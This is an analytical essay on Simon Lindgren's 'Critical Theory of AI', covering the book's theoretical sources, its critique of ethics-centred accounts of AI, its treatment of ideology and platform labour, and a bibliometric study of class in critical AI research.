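# Simon Lindgren's Critical Theory of AI: its argument and reception

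## What kind of book is it, and which ideas does it build on?

*Critical Theory of AI* is a short academic book by Simon Lindgren, professor of sociology at Umeå University in Sweden. Polity Press published it in October 2023. Lindgren treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of power and conflict. He draws on critical theory, a kind of social theory that the Frankfurt School began in the 1930s to analyse domination in society and help end it. According to the publisher's description of *Critical Theory of AI* (2024), social analysis of AI "risks getting scaled down" to ethics, responsibility and fairness, and Lindgren wants to discuss those issues "in terms of power and contention".

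*Critical Theory of AI* is a work of applied theory, in which Lindgren takes concepts that others developed for other purposes, often long before computers mattered, and applies them to AI. The reference list is long as a result, filling pages 171 to 201 of a 209-page book. The eight chapters are, in order, "AI and critical theory", "AI assemblage", "Ideology behind AI", "Ideology within AI", "Social machines", "AI at work", "AI subjects" and "AI in the loop". (An assemblage is a shifting whole made of people, machines, institutions, laws and ideas, whose effects no single part produces alone.) The e-book went on sale on 17 October 2023 and the hardback ten days later, but the copyright date is 2024, so a citation to "Lindgren 2024" usually means this book.

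Lindgren came to AI from the study of digital media. NordMedia Network's profile *Simon Lindgren, Professor* lists three earlier books, *New Noise* (2013), *Digital Media & Society* (2017) and *Data Theory* (2020). His Umeå University page, *Simon Lindgren*, gives his topic as "politics, power, and resistance at the intersection of society and digital technologies" and includes computational text analysis among his methods. He also directs DIGSUM, the university's Centre for Digital Social Research, where sociologists work with colleagues from eight other disciplines, including law, economics and informatics. *Critical Theory of AI* (2023), the university's announcement of his May 2023 lecture on the forthcoming book, lists him as editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Digital Social Research*, which published the article that much of the book's view of technology comes from.

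### Four ideas from social theory

The Frankfurt School was a loose group of philosophers and social scientists around the Institute for Social Research, founded in Frankfurt in 1923. Its best-known statement of purpose is a 1937 essay by Max Horkheimer, the institute's director. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), Horkheimer contrasted critical theory with "traditional" theory, which takes the existing social order as given and describes it much as a physicist describes facts. He did not think such research worthless, but he objected that researchers who borrow their categories from the existing order help to keep it in place, usually without noticing. A critical theorist also examines her own position, and wants her work to help people who are trying to free themselves from domination.

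Marx had expected the workers of advanced capitalist countries to overthrow capitalism, but in Germany many of them turned to fascism instead. In their early research, Horkheimer and his colleagues looked for the reasons in the family, mass culture and the psychology of obedience, because anyone who wants to change a society has to know why people put up with it. Theodor Adorno and a team of psychologists at Berkeley later built a scale to measure traits such as rigid conformity and contempt for weakness, and published the results as *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950).

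Many scholars now also use the label for feminist, anti-racist and postcolonial theory, and for French post-structuralists, who doubted that reason or truth could stand outside power. Lindgren uses it in this wide sense. Ove Christensen's review *Algorithmic capitalism* (2023) identifies Michel Foucault, Louis Althusser and Bruno Latour among Lindgren's sources, alongside the older critical theory. The book therefore draws on a wider group than Horkheimer and Adorno, and these thinkers did not agree with one another.

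Ideology is one example. Freeden (1998), in *Ideology*, judged the concept "split almost irreconcilably" between two meanings. In the Marxist one, an ideology consists of false beliefs that hide domination. A miner who loses his job when the whole industry closes, for example, might blame his own laziness. His belief is false, it shields the people who closed the mines from blame, and he holds it because he grew up where everyone explains success by effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Frankfurt School lists the same three features: the belief is defective, it helps keep domination going, and it comes from social conditions that the believer does not see.

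In the broader meaning, an ideology is the set of values and meanings through which a society, or a group within it, works. Liberalism and conservatism are ideologies in this sense, and so is the outlook of whoever is criticising them. Calling a belief ideological in this sense describes it without making the accusation that the Marxist sense carries. The word's meaning has shifted since it was coined. Antoine Destutt de Tracy, who is usually credited with coining it, meant a science of ideas that would cure people of a "false and blind consciousness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025). By 1893 Friedrich Engels was using "false consciousness" for the condition of the ideologist himself.

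Christensen found "ideology" used in Lindgren's book to mean both false beliefs and shared values. The titles of chapters 3 and 4 distinguish ideology "behind" AI from ideology "within" it. This distinction is about where ideology is located and does not settle which meaning applies.

Foucault, a French philosopher and historian, began as a Marxist but moved away from Marxism. He doubted that a critic can sort true consciousness from distorted consciousness, and instead asked how a society comes to treat certain statements as true and how that affects people. He argued that power and knowledge always occur together, and he gave neither priority. His best-known example is the prison, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* discusses at length. Because inmates cannot leave, the staff can observe them and compile a psychological profile of each one. The staff then use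 the profiles to refine their control and alter the inmates' behaviour. Foucault thought that schools, hospitals and factories worked in much the same way.

Prisons regularly produce repeat offenders, and reformers have said since the beginning that better management would fix this. Foucault also argued that these plans for reform help keep the prison going, because they provide a standing excuse for its failures. A critic might use the same reasoning against ethics guidelines for AI. Its weakness is that if every proposed reform counts as part of the problem, even a successful reform could not be evidence against the theory.

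One use of the word "discourse" also comes from Foucault, meaning the language and practice that determine what counts as true. Lindgren describes discourse as "power and knowledge embedded in language and social practice" (p. 130, quoted by Christensen).

Interpellation is the least familiar of the four ideas. Louis Althusser, a French Marxist philosopher and Foucault's mentor, used the term for the way institutions make people into subjects of a certain kind by addressing them. In one of his examples (Althusser, 1970), a policeman in the street shouts "Hey, you there!" and somebody turns round. By turning, that person accepts that the call was meant for him and accepts the place it assigns him. In a gentler example, a friend knocks, you ask who is there, the friend answers "It's me", and you open the door. Without thinking about it, you have both confirmed that you are particular people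 with an established relationship.

In Althusser's account, ideology works through habit and ritual more than through argument. He borrowed from Pascal the advice that a person who kneels and moves his lips in prayer will come to believe. He rejected the old story that priests or despots invent lies to keep the people quiet, because ideology can work without anyone lying. A present-day example would be a delivery app that greets its couriers as "independent partners". A courier who logs in and plans his day like a small businessman has taken up that role, though no one persuaded him of anything. Christensen reports that Lindgren applies the idea to technology, arguing roughly that technologies in use are part of how people are addressed and positioned.

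Althusser wrote that ideology recruits everybody, expressly including himself and his reader, so the critic cannot criticize it from outside. He hoped for a science that could break with ideology while speaking from inside it. The Frankfurt theorists had a similar problem, because they wanted to start from what people themselves experience as unjust but also thought that domination had shaped that experience.

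### From a research agenda to two books

None of this theory was prominent when Lindgren first set out a programme for studying AI. He and his Umeå colleague Jonny Holmström introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Digital Social Research* with *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They complained that the people who study AI are mostly the people who build it, and that social scientists had been slow to start studying it. They called for "a truly social science of AI" and proposed four building blocks for it.

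The first is humans and machines in context. Researchers should study how people and AI systems interact in everyday social settings, and should go well beyond usability, fairness and responsibility, a demand that anticipates the book. The second, AI agents as social actors, draws on actor-network theory, developed by Latour and others, which gives human and non-human agents equal standing in the analysis. For example, Latour uses the term "delegation" to describe how engineers hand a task to a device, which then shapes what people do next, sometimes in ways nobody planned.

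The third building block is AI as social construction. How people talk about AI affects what the term means, which hopes and fears they attach to it, and how they use it. The fourth is AI, datafication and research methods. Datafication, the turning of social life into data, changes both what researchers study and how they study it. Lindgren and Holmström worried that the volume of numerical data would push other methods aside, and they recommended combining computation with interpretation and fieldwork. All four building blocks involve what they called mutual shaping, in which society and AI influence each other.

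Their opening illustration deserves some caution. They use Langdon Winner's story that the builder Robert Moses, out of prejudice, had New York's overpasses designed to keep buses, and with them poor and Black residents, off the parkways. The article they cite for it, by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, has "urban legends" in its title and treats the story sceptically. The general point, that a design can favour some people over others, holds even if the story is false.

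The 2020 article's long reference list has no entry for Marx, Horkheimer, Althusser or Foucault. The article discusses power and oppression, but its theory comes mostly from science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and their technologies make each other. In the book, Lindgren kept Latour and the social shaping of technology, the view that social and economic interests influence which technologies people build and how those technologies work. He added a theory of domination. Combining the two takes effort, because an approach that treats people and machines on equal terms has no obvious place for the ruling class that Marxists start from.

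At about the same time, Lindgren was editing the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is easy to confuse with *Critical Theory of AI*. Edward Elgar published the *Handbook* in November 2023, a few weeks after Polity published *Critical Theory of AI*. The first part of the *Handbook* has nearly the same title as the opening chapter of the Polity book. Umeå University's announcement of its *TAIGA Seminar on Critical Theory and AI with Simon Lindgren* (2025) credited him with a book called "Critical Theory and AI".

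The *Handbook* and *Critical Theory of AI* are very different books. In his *Book review* of the *Handbook*, Jürgen Rudolph (2024) counted 76 chapters by 127 authors over 940 pages. Its seven parts run from conceptual questions through political economy, regulation and bias to particular settings such as policing, health care and schools. Lindgren wrote the introduction and, with the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, a chapter on technological solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social and political problems. Other people wrote the remaining 74 chapters, some of which conflict with his position. Kaisla Kajava and Nitin Sawhney, for instance, advise writers to stop using words like "agency" and "autonomy" for AI, since such words draw attention away from the humans responsible. That advice is hard to reconcile with the 2020 proposal to treat AI agents as social actors.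 A claim from the *Handbook* is therefore poor evidence of what Lindgren argues in *Critical Theory of AI*, unless it comes from a chapter he wrote.

Both volumes belong to critical AI studies, research that examines AI through power, inequality and political economy. Lindgren later helped to measure how much of that field deals with the Frankfurt School's original concerns. For *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024) searched a large index of academic publications, screened 1,212 results by hand and kept 300 full articles, about 2.6 million words. They then used a machine-learning program to group articles with similar wording into clusters. The vocabulary of class appeared mainly in two clusters totaling 95 articles, while race and gender came up much more widely. The search terms included "marx" and "capitalis", so the sample, as they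 acknowledged, partly reflects their own idea of the field. Although those terms favored work on class, the topic was still concentrated in a subfield with about a third of the articles. That subfield is the closest to the Marxist side of Lindgren's book.

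## Why does Lindgren find technical and ethical accounts of AI insufficient?

Christensen writes in *Algorithmic capitalism* that people asked what ChatGPT is usually describe either the technology (the programming, the machine learning, perhaps the brilliant engineers) or its uses, including the jobs that might disappear. On Christensen's reading, Lindgren thinks both answers can raise good questions, but objects mainly that both start by treating AI as a finished object with a given use, which people can then take up or leave alone.

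Lindgren and Holmström objected in 2020 that most research questions about AI still came from the technologies themselves, so that researchers asked whether a system was adequate, efficient or responsible. The inclusion of "responsible" extends the objection to ethical research. An ethicist who asks how to make a particular system fair has usually already accepted the system and the purpose its owner chose for it.

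In its description of Lindgren's book, the publisher calls this an "AI first" perspective, but grants that ethics, responsibility and fairness are "important issues". The objection is therefore to starting with them. Lindgren argues that an AI system works only as part of a larger arrangement of people, firms, laws and ideas. Economic interests shape that arrangement, which is why technology "must be understood in relation to political economy" (pp. 9 and 14, quoted by Christensen). It also gives some people power over others. Anyone who examines only the device, or only its fairness, takes that distribution of power for granted, so Lindgren wants the analysis to begin with power.

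The last step is the weakest because, even if power matters a great deal, an investigator may still be able to examine it by starting from the device.

### The gunman and the assemblage

Lindgren calls this larger arrangement an assemblage in the book's second chapter, and Christensen explains it with an example from Latour. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour compares two American slogans. People who want to restrict gun sales say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. In the NRA's version, the gun is a neutral tool that leaves a good man good and only makes a murderer more efficient. In the opposing version, which Latour admits he is caricaturing, the gun more or less takes control, and an innocent citizen becomes a criminal because he is holding it.

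Latour rejects both. Suppose an angry man wants to hurt someone but is not strong enough, so he picks up a gun. Once he is holding it, he wants to kill. Neither the man nor the gun had that goal beforehand, and Latour attributes it to the combination of the two. The gun has changed as well, from a thing in a drawer to a weapon pointed at somebody. Latour concludes that responsibility for the killing has to be shared among all the "actants", his word for anything, human or not, that affects what happens. He also points out that you can describe the gun as something the gun lobby puts into the hands of children, which makes a whole industry part of the account.

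His other well-known example is the speed bump, which FutureLearn summarises in a course on his work. By building bumps into the road, engineers change a driver's reason for slowing down from protecting pedestrians to protecting the car's suspension.

Lindgren accepts that technologies have agency in the limited sense that they affect what goes on around them, but he does not accept technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt to it. A speed bump changes how people drive, but a council decided to build it and can remove it. Latour makes the same point when he calls the neutral tool and the machine that nobody can master two symmetrical myths. The editors who introduce Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* place his approach between determinism and the view that technologies simply result from negotiation among people and institutions.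 In Latour's approach, artifacts also affect the result, because the material world resists some of what people try to do with it.

Lindgren also sees technological determinism as political. When a manager says that AI is here and everyone must adapt, he presents a decision as inevitable, which benefits the people who made it. Lindgren's alternative, the social shaping of technology, includes those people and their interests in the explanation.

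Latour's example of the gunman supports only part of this. Latour shows that the combination matters, but not which part of it matters most. He writes that how much a gun changes its holder depends on the holder's other ties. To show that economic interests dominate the AI assemblage, Lindgren needs separate evidence about ownership, money and control, which the concept of assemblage can help him find.

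Talk of assemblages can also hide people. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *How do we visualise an assemblage?*, reports that Lindgren discusses this problem himself (pp. 37-38). Lindgren quotes Tarleton Gillespie's worry that such talk obscures the people who debate the models, clean the data and tune the parameters. He then quotes Nick Seaver, who pictures huge networked boxes "with hundreds of hands reaching into them".

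Carrigan (2025) raises a different objection in *The misuse of the concept of assemblage within digital social science*, which criticises a trend in the field. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze developed the concept to describe wholes whose parts are relatively independent of one another. If the parts exist only through their place in the whole, the whole is an ordinary totality and doesn't need a new term. Lindgren may be open to this criticism because he writes of people and AI as interconnected in a more encompassing "machinery" (p. 86), an idea Christensen summarises as a "heterogeneous totality".

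If the parts are independent, a trade union could take over a company's scheduling software and run it for the staff's benefit. Otherwise, the software would still serve the company's interests, whoever ran it. Lindgren insists that things could be different, which is easier to defend if the parts are independent.

Lindgren could also make most of his case without Deleuze's vocabulary. Carrigan (2024), in *Against an instrumentalist understanding of AI*, quotes an article by critical realists, who hold that real social structures lie behind the events we observe. The article describes AI as open systems embedded in other open systems, tied to regulation, supply chains and national economies. Carrigan thinks this point is important but can be made without the vocabulary of critical realism.

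The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, defends the assemblage view as an ethical stance. He recommends it because it helps people question who benefits from AI, not because it is truer than other views. This avoids the dispute about what assemblages are, but an engineer who does not already want to question who benefits then has no reason to adopt the view. Lindgren needs it to be a good description of AI as well.

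### What a fairness correction changes

In a hypothetical example that is not from Lindgren's book, a company uses software to screen applicants for supervisor jobs. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the software shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 180 of the women (18%). After complaints, the supplier adds a fairness correction. The correction raises the cut-off score for men and lowers it for women until 240 of each (24%) are shortlisted.

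An engineer would ask whether the scores predict who will do the job well, and how much the correction reduces their accuracy. An ethicist would ask whether equal shortlisting rates are the right kind of fairness, who is responsible for mistakes, and whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation. A critical theorist would ask who wanted the software and what they gain from it. She would also ask whose careers were used to define a good supervisor, and what happens to people who learn to describe themselves in whatever way the software rewards.

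The correction moves 60 places from men to women, but the shortlist still has 480 names and the software still rejects 1,520 people. The employer still decides what counts as merit and keeps everyone's data. The jobs pay the same, and rejected applicants have no more means of challenging the result than before. The AI Now Institute studies the influence of technology companies, and its *Artificial Power* describes this pattern in hiring, banking and criminal justice. The systems concentrate power among the organisations that use them, and the people subject to them often cannot see how they work or contest the outcome.

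Still, the correction helps 60 women who would otherwise have heard nothing. A critical theorist who lists everything the correction leaves unchanged must also say whether 240 and 240 is better than 300 and 180. She needs a view about fairness, and therefore some ethics, because analyzing the assemblage does not answer that question.

There is some evidence that critics of capitalism and fairness researchers work separately. Ericson and colleagues, who include Lindgren, cite his book for the remark that "bias" and "fairness" can sound somewhat corporate from the standpoint of critical theory. In their sample of critical AI research, "bias" appeared on average 14.26 times per article outside the class-and-capitalism clusters and 3.14 times inside them. For "fairness", the figures were 6.01 and 1.19. They suggest that talk of bias can make deep social problems look like glitches. But they also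 found that many articles in the cluster closest to mainstream AI ethics used such terms to criticise corporate ethics. The counts show that the two groups use different words, but they are much weaker evidence that either group overlooks power.

### Is AI ethics already about power?

The philosopher Rosalie Waelen, who wrote about Lindgren's book in 2025, argued in 2022 that AI ethics is already a critical theory, meaning a theory that studies power in order to help emancipate people. She restates each of the principles found in most ethics guidelines in terms of power.

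Her argument depends on distinguishing power-to from power-over. Power-to, or dispositional power, is the ability to bring about outcomes that matter. Power-over, or relational power, takes several forms. One person may get another to do something he would not otherwise do. Laws, institutions and norms may systematically favour one group over another. Power can also shape what people believe and want, the form that interested Foucault most.

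On this account, transparency gives people power-to, because someone who knows how a system judged her is better able to respond. Privacy does too, since Waelen understands it as control over one's own information. Justice mainly concerns power-over, especially that of institutions that limit what some groups can do. Responsibility and trust protect people who are subject to someone else's power. These are standard principles in AI ethics. A 2019 comparison of 84 sets of guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 and justice or fairness in 68.

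If Waelen is right, Lindgren cannot object that ethics is about something other than power. She agrees with much of his complaint, though. She thinks guidelines work too much like checklists and neglect the social and political context, and she proposes analyzing power as the remedy. She also concedes that the concern with emancipation is usually not explicit.

Waelen shows that you can restate the principles in terms of power, but a company can adopt them without doing so. Her definition also leaves out Horkheimer's demand for self-examination, so a company's ethics team could meet the definition without asking why the company employs the team.

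Her distinction is still useful to Lindgren. Suppose the employer in the hiring example starts sending every rejected applicant an explanation. The applicants gain a little power-to, since they can now correct an error or improve an application, but the employer's power over them hardly changes. Much of Lindgren's criticism of ethical accounts of AI fits this pattern, in which a reform adds to people's abilities but leaves the power relationship as it was.

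In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), Emanuele Ratti argues that critics often attack the wrong target because "AI ethics" names three different activities. In "ethics and AI", people judge what a system does by outside standards, such as human rights, and need to know little about how it works internally. Ratti places Waelen in this group. In "ethics in AI", designers try to build moral commitments into the system, as the supplier did with its fairness correction. In "ethics of AI", researchers study how a system and its setting change each other.

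Much of the design work consists of what Ratti calls "techno-fixes", but even these involve moral choices. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its maker said it was fair because the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same risk for Black and white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica said it was unfair because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be rated high risk than white defendants who did not. The two sides used different measures of fairness, and choosing between those measures was a moral choice that further measurement could not settle.

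Ratti's main example of a misplaced criticism is Luke Munn's attack on ethical principles as meaningless and toothless. Ratti replies that principles resemble a constitution, giving a general direction that each community has to turn into rules. A critic who complains that they do not tell an engineer what to build is judging "ethics and AI" by the standards of "ethics in AI". This reply answers the charge of vagueness well. Ratti mentions the charge of toothlessness but does not really take it up, and the reply answers it poorly because courts usually enforce constitutions but usually do not enforce a company's AI principles.

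Ratti does not discuss Lindgren, but his scheme helps show which kinds of work the complaint about "AI first" analysis applies to. The complaint fits the design work best, since a designer who corrects a hiring tool must begin with the tool. It fits "ethics and AI" less well, because people who start from human rights are starting from society's commitments, even if they say little about who owns the system. It hardly fits "ethics of AI", because Ratti's third group is doing the research Lindgren and Holmström asked for, on how society and AI shape each other.

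Ownership and profit remain in the background even in Ratti's "ethics of AI," which asks how AI affects people's ability to pursue a good life within shared practices such as medicine and higher education. Ratti does write that ethicists inside companies have to persuade colleagues to accept limits that may reduce profits, and he recalls that Google dismissed leading members of its ethics team. He concludes that such ethicists need to understand management. A critical theorist would say that the main obstacle is the companies' pursuit of profit, which Ratti treats as a gap in the ethicists' training.

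Mühlhoff is closer to Lindgren on this. He warns that researchers who uncover bias and measure fairness end up fixing bugs for the industry unless they also confront the profits that depend on automated injustice. He wants ethicists to ally with critical theories, including feminism, postcolonial studies and critical race theory, and to ask who gains power from a technology and who goes unheard.

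But he does not want critical theory to replace ethics. In his two-step method, ethicists first examine where their own ideas about AI came from and whose interests those ideas serve. They must then make judgments, in particular about which technologies a society should allow and how the state should regulate them. He thinks scholars who question everything and never judge leave the decisions to others. Ethicists must also take the first step themselves, rather than leave it to critical theorists, because its purpose is to change the people who judge. This is a problem for any approach in which Lindgren's readers supply the critique and others supply the norms. Lindgren himself seems to see the need for a norm, since he borrows one from Habermas.

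### Which versions of the claim survive?

The strongest version of Lindgren's criticism, that ethics as such cannot deal with power, is wrong. Waelen and Mühlhoff both do ethics by analysing power, and Ratti describes a body of work on how AI and the settings where it is used affect each other. The criticism is right in a narrower form, because much work on fairness, especially technical work, takes the system and its owner's purposes as given. Ratti says roughly this about techno-fixes while defending the people who make them, and Waelen says something similar about checklists. This is a fault in common practice that ethics itself could correct.

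The claim that analysis must begin with power is harder to assess. It is good advice when the starting point settles the answer in advance. For example, a team hired by an employer to correct its screening software is unlikely to recommend getting rid of it. But Ratti's own paper contains a counterexample to the claim as a general rule. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used American program that predicted which patients were at high risk of illness. It rated Black patients as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. The researchers found the cause while working within the "AI first" framing of the problem. The program used past spending on health care as a stand-in for ill health, and people who have trouble getting care spend less on it.

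The researchers began by studying a program, but to explain its results they needed to know about inequality in American health care, information the program did not contain. A better variable would correct the scores, but it would not make it easier for the patients whose scores were wrong to see a doctor.

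## What does the book say about ideology, work and democratic control?

The health program that Obermeyer's team examined treated Black patients worse because of the data its designers chose, even without a rule about race. What Lindgren calls ideology within AI includes the values that people build into a system, on purpose or not. He separates this from ideology behind AI, the beliefs that lead people to build and sell AI, and gives each a chapter.

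Waelen and van Wynsberghe (2025), in *Considering the Social and Economic Sustainability of AI*, use Lindgren's distinction to describe a loop. Companies such as OpenAI and Google develop their products in a mostly white and male, strongly pro-market environment, and as people come to rely on the products, that environment's outlook spreads and gets stronger.

### Ideology behind AI

One belief behind AI is that new technology means progress. In *Algorithmic capitalism*, Christensen traces it to the Enlightenment idea that history moves upward as people invent new technologies and ways of organising. Someone who believes this can describe the disruption of an industry as necessary for progress without asking who is harmed.

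Lindgren also uses the Marxist term reification. As Waelen and van Wynsberghe explain it, people reify something when they forget where it came from and treat it as given or unavoidable. They respond that AI is contingent, and point out that some countries banned embryonic stem cell research while others went ahead with it.

Lindgren connects this with mythology, writing that "AI is driven by myths that animate it as magic" (p. 94, quoted by Rudolph). He says more in the introduction to the *Handbook*, where he describes AI as a mythology that people keep repeating in marketing, at conferences, in business manifestos and in overblown media reports.

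Rakowski, Kowalikova and Polak (2025) develop the idea in *Digital Mythologies*, using the French critic Roland Barthes's account of myth. For Barthes, a myth makes something that people did in history look like a fact of nature. For example, the heads of Google and Microsoft have compared AI to fire and electricity (Rudolph, Ismail and colleagues, 2025, *Don't believe the hype*). Nobody owns fire, so the comparison distracts from the fact that a few companies own the leading AI systems.

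This kind of analysis works well on claims that AI is inevitable or neutral, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do. Rudolph and colleagues include "AI is intelligent" in their list of myths, and cite critics who expected ever-larger models to bring diminishing returns. AI has become far more capable since they wrote. A claim can serve the seller's interests and still be true, so a critic has to check separately whether it is true.

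Lindgren's main objection to talk of disruption is that "the tech industry has always tended to serve existing power relations" (p. 65, quoted by Christensen). Whether he is right depends on which relations he means. If he means that the same companies remain dominant, there are obvious counterexamples. In January 2025 the little-known Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value in a day. But DeepSeek's success did not change the position of employees in relation to employers, or of users in relation to the companies that hold their data. The claim is more plausible about these relations, though "always" is a strong word. Testing it would require saying in advance what would count as a real change, perhaps a lasting rise in the share of income that goes to workers.

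Lindgren seems uneasy with the simplest Marxist explanation, that the ruling class imposes its ideas on everyone else. According to Rakowski and colleagues, he says critical theory can see AI as ideological because it tends to reinforce the dominant ideology, but he objects that this view leaves little room for people who resist. Rakowski and colleagues offer their own example of resistance, #MeToo, in which women used commercial platforms to turn private experiences of harassment into a shared accusation that the platforms' owners did not write.

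### Ideology within AI

Ericson and colleagues argue that AI systems tend to be conservative because developers train them on records of the past to predict how people will perform or which category they belong to. If a bank has mostly lent to people from certain districts, a model trained on its records may favour the same districts. The new loans then become the records for the next model. This can happen even if nobody at the bank is prejudiced, and because the result looks like a technical finding, it can be harder to challenge than a loan officer's opinion.

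Lindgren goes beyond the usual complaint about bias by taking up Yarden Katz's *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), which presents AI as a "technology of whiteness" (p. 138, reported by Christensen). Katz holds that AI both serves and mimics the logic of white supremacy. It mimics that logic, Katz argues, because "AI" has never had a stable meaning and has been redefined to suit its funders, from the Cold War military to Silicon Valley. Ideas about who counts as white have likewise shifted to suit people in power. Lindgren makes a related point in the *Handbook* when he calls AI an "empty signifier", a term with so little fixed content that rival groups can fight over what it means.

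The charge is much harder to answer than a charge of bias. If a face-recognition program makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people, engineers can train it on more varied photographs. But if Katz is right, a more accurate program might only help the police watch the same neighbourhoods more efficiently.

One project described in Lindgren's own *Handbook* is difficult to fit into this account. Abeba Birhane and Zeerak Talat describe Te Hiku's work in New Zealand, where Māori speakers wanted to keep their language alive. Rudolph reports that 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days, and that the project used the recordings to build a speech-recognition model that was 86% accurate. The project used machine learning for a purpose close to the opposite of white supremacy. Katz's claim can still hold for AI as an industry and a label, but it does not hold for every use of the technique.

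*Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) adds a useful distinction between the ideological content of what an AI system generates and the ideological implications of how it generates it. A company could rely on badly paid workers to train a chatbot that gives impeccably anti-racist answers, and a critic who read only the answers would miss the workers' poor pay.

### Work and energy in "algorithmically driven digital capitalism"

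The phrase is Lindgren's (p. 23). Christensen quotes it after listing examples in his own words: food couriers and taxi drivers who work through platforms, underpaid workers in the global South who give feedback to image-recognition programs, and the carbon dioxide from training and running the systems.

Platform companies split a job into tasks and pay for each one separately. For example, a courier paid €4 per delivery earns €12 in an hour with three deliveries and €4 in an hour with one. A restaurant that employed her at €12 an hour would pay her €12 in both. The platform makes her bear the cost of the slow hour, and usually the cost of illness and a broken bicycle as well. Christensen sees this as a setback for rights that labour movements fought for.

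AI matters to this arrangement because software assigns the tasks and rates the people who do them. Employers can use similar tools on ordinary employees, and Ericson and colleagues mention Amazon's warehouses. But who pays for slow hours depends on the contract and labour law, not the software. A company could use the same program to schedule couriers on fixed wages. This supports Lindgren's view that technology has to be studied together with the economy, but it also means that AI itself accounts for less of the harm.

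Waelen and van Wynsberghe largely confirm the description of data work, in which people label images, filter out harmful material or correct a chatbot's answers. Some of these workers find tasks through online platforms, have no employer and are paid per task. Others work for outsourcing companies, usually on short contracts. Low pay, insecurity and weak legal protection are common in both groups. They cite a 2023 *Time* investigation, which found that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic, and a report on prisoners in Finland who trained AI as part of their prison labour.

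They acknowledge that such work can help people shut out of the ordinary labour market, such as women caring for relatives or migrants still learning the language, but they do not think this excuses exploitation. Their article is good evidence that these conditions exist, but it is conceptual and uses no data of its own, so it gives only weak support for claims about how common they are now. It mainly covers online tasks, with much less on couriers and taxi drivers.

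They go too far when they write that exploited labour makes it possible for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to have some of the highest revenues in the world. The *Forbes* ranking they cite shows how much these companies earn, but not how much of the money depends on cheap data work. All four had large businesses in retail, software or advertising long before chatbots.

The article supports the claim that AI harms the environment but doesn't quantify the total harm. Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, chip factories can deplete local water supplies, and mining for metals can pollute drinking water. These harms often fall on people who make little use of AI. AI can also reduce waste, for example by helping farmers monitor their crops, but van Wynsberghe and a colleague argued in earlier work that anyone who claims such a benefit should also count what the system consumes.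 Neither Christensen's "unimaginable amounts of CO2" nor the article's "significant amounts of energy" is precise enough for that calculation.

*Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022) accepts that an analysis of AI should include resources, labour and infrastructure, but warns that a very broad view can lose sight of how power becomes concentrated. As a remedy it proposes political economy, the study of how societies organise and control production. For Lindgren's argument, this means that an account of capitalism has to trace harms such as underpaid work and polluted rivers to someone who profits and is able to decide otherwise, as well as listing them.

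### How much critical research deals with class?

Lindgren's study with Ericson and Dobbe shows how many other critics of AI trace harms back to capitalism in this way. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in the Scopus index on 22 June 2023 and found 1,212 results. Ericson did most of the screening, in random order to reduce bias, and kept about 380. The team could obtain the full text of 309 and dropped nine that were mainly in languages other than English, leaving 300.

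The researchers compared the articles' wording with a program called doc2vec, which turns each article into a list of 300 numbers, so that similar articles get similar lists. They then sorted the lists into groups with a standard method, k-means, which requires the user to choose the number of groups. After some experimenting they settled on six, because the resulting chart was readable and made reasonable sense. Two of the groups make up the 95 articles on class and capitalism. One is about labour and capital, and the other is about surveillance and power, which the researchers included because of its links to work on "surveillance capitalism".

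They concluded that writing on class and capitalism forms a fairly separate subfield, whereas race, gender and colonialism appear more widely. Readers can check this by using the published averages to estimate what share of a term's uses falls within the 95 articles. An evenly spread term would have a share of about 32%.

| Search term | Average uses per article, class and capitalism groups | Average uses per article, other groups | Estimated share of all uses in the class and capitalism groups |
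|---|---|---|---|
| capitalism/capitalist | 16.05 | 3.71 | 67% |
| Marx/Marxist | 5.73 | 1.89 | 58% |
| class | 1.22 | 0.72 | 44% |
| coloni- (colonial, colonialism) | 8.25 | 2.52 | 60% |
| raci- (racial, racism) | 7.84 | 7.36 | 33% |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 | 17% |

The conclusion holds for capitalism and Marx. Race is spread almost perfectly evenly across the groups, and gender is common but appears more in the other groups. The word "class" fits less well, since more than half of its uses are outside the supposed subfield. Some of those uses may not refer to social class, because in machine learning a "class" is a category that a program sorts things into. The conclusion fails for colonialism, whose vocabulary is concentrated in the same articles as the vocabulary of capitalism.

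There are other reasons for caution besides the circular search terms, which also included "feminis" and "decolonial". Because the program groups articles by their wording, some difference in wording between the groups is guaranteed. The sample excluded whole books, which are common in this field, so *Critical Theory of AI* could not have been in it. The study also says that words beginning with "patriarch" are more frequent inside the class and capitalism groups, but its table shows 0.55 uses per article inside those groups and 1.24 outside.

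They also read the titles and abstracts of the 95 articles and looked more closely at some of the papers. Many applied Marxist theory to AI, with little connection to research on how people develop and use it. They warn that such work may lack empirical grounding. The warning fairly applies to Lindgren's book, which also starts from theory and applies it to AI.

### How do AI systems form subjects?

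Lindgren uses Althusser's idea of interpellation to extend his analysis from the economy to the individual. Christensen sees this idea in the book's account of how technologies address their users.

For example, a taxi app's rating system shows a driver that he has 4.7 stars and needs 4.8 for a "gold" badge. He starts offering passengers water and stops arguing about routes. After a few months he may think of himself as a 4.7 driver who ought to do better, although the company invented both the scale and the badge.

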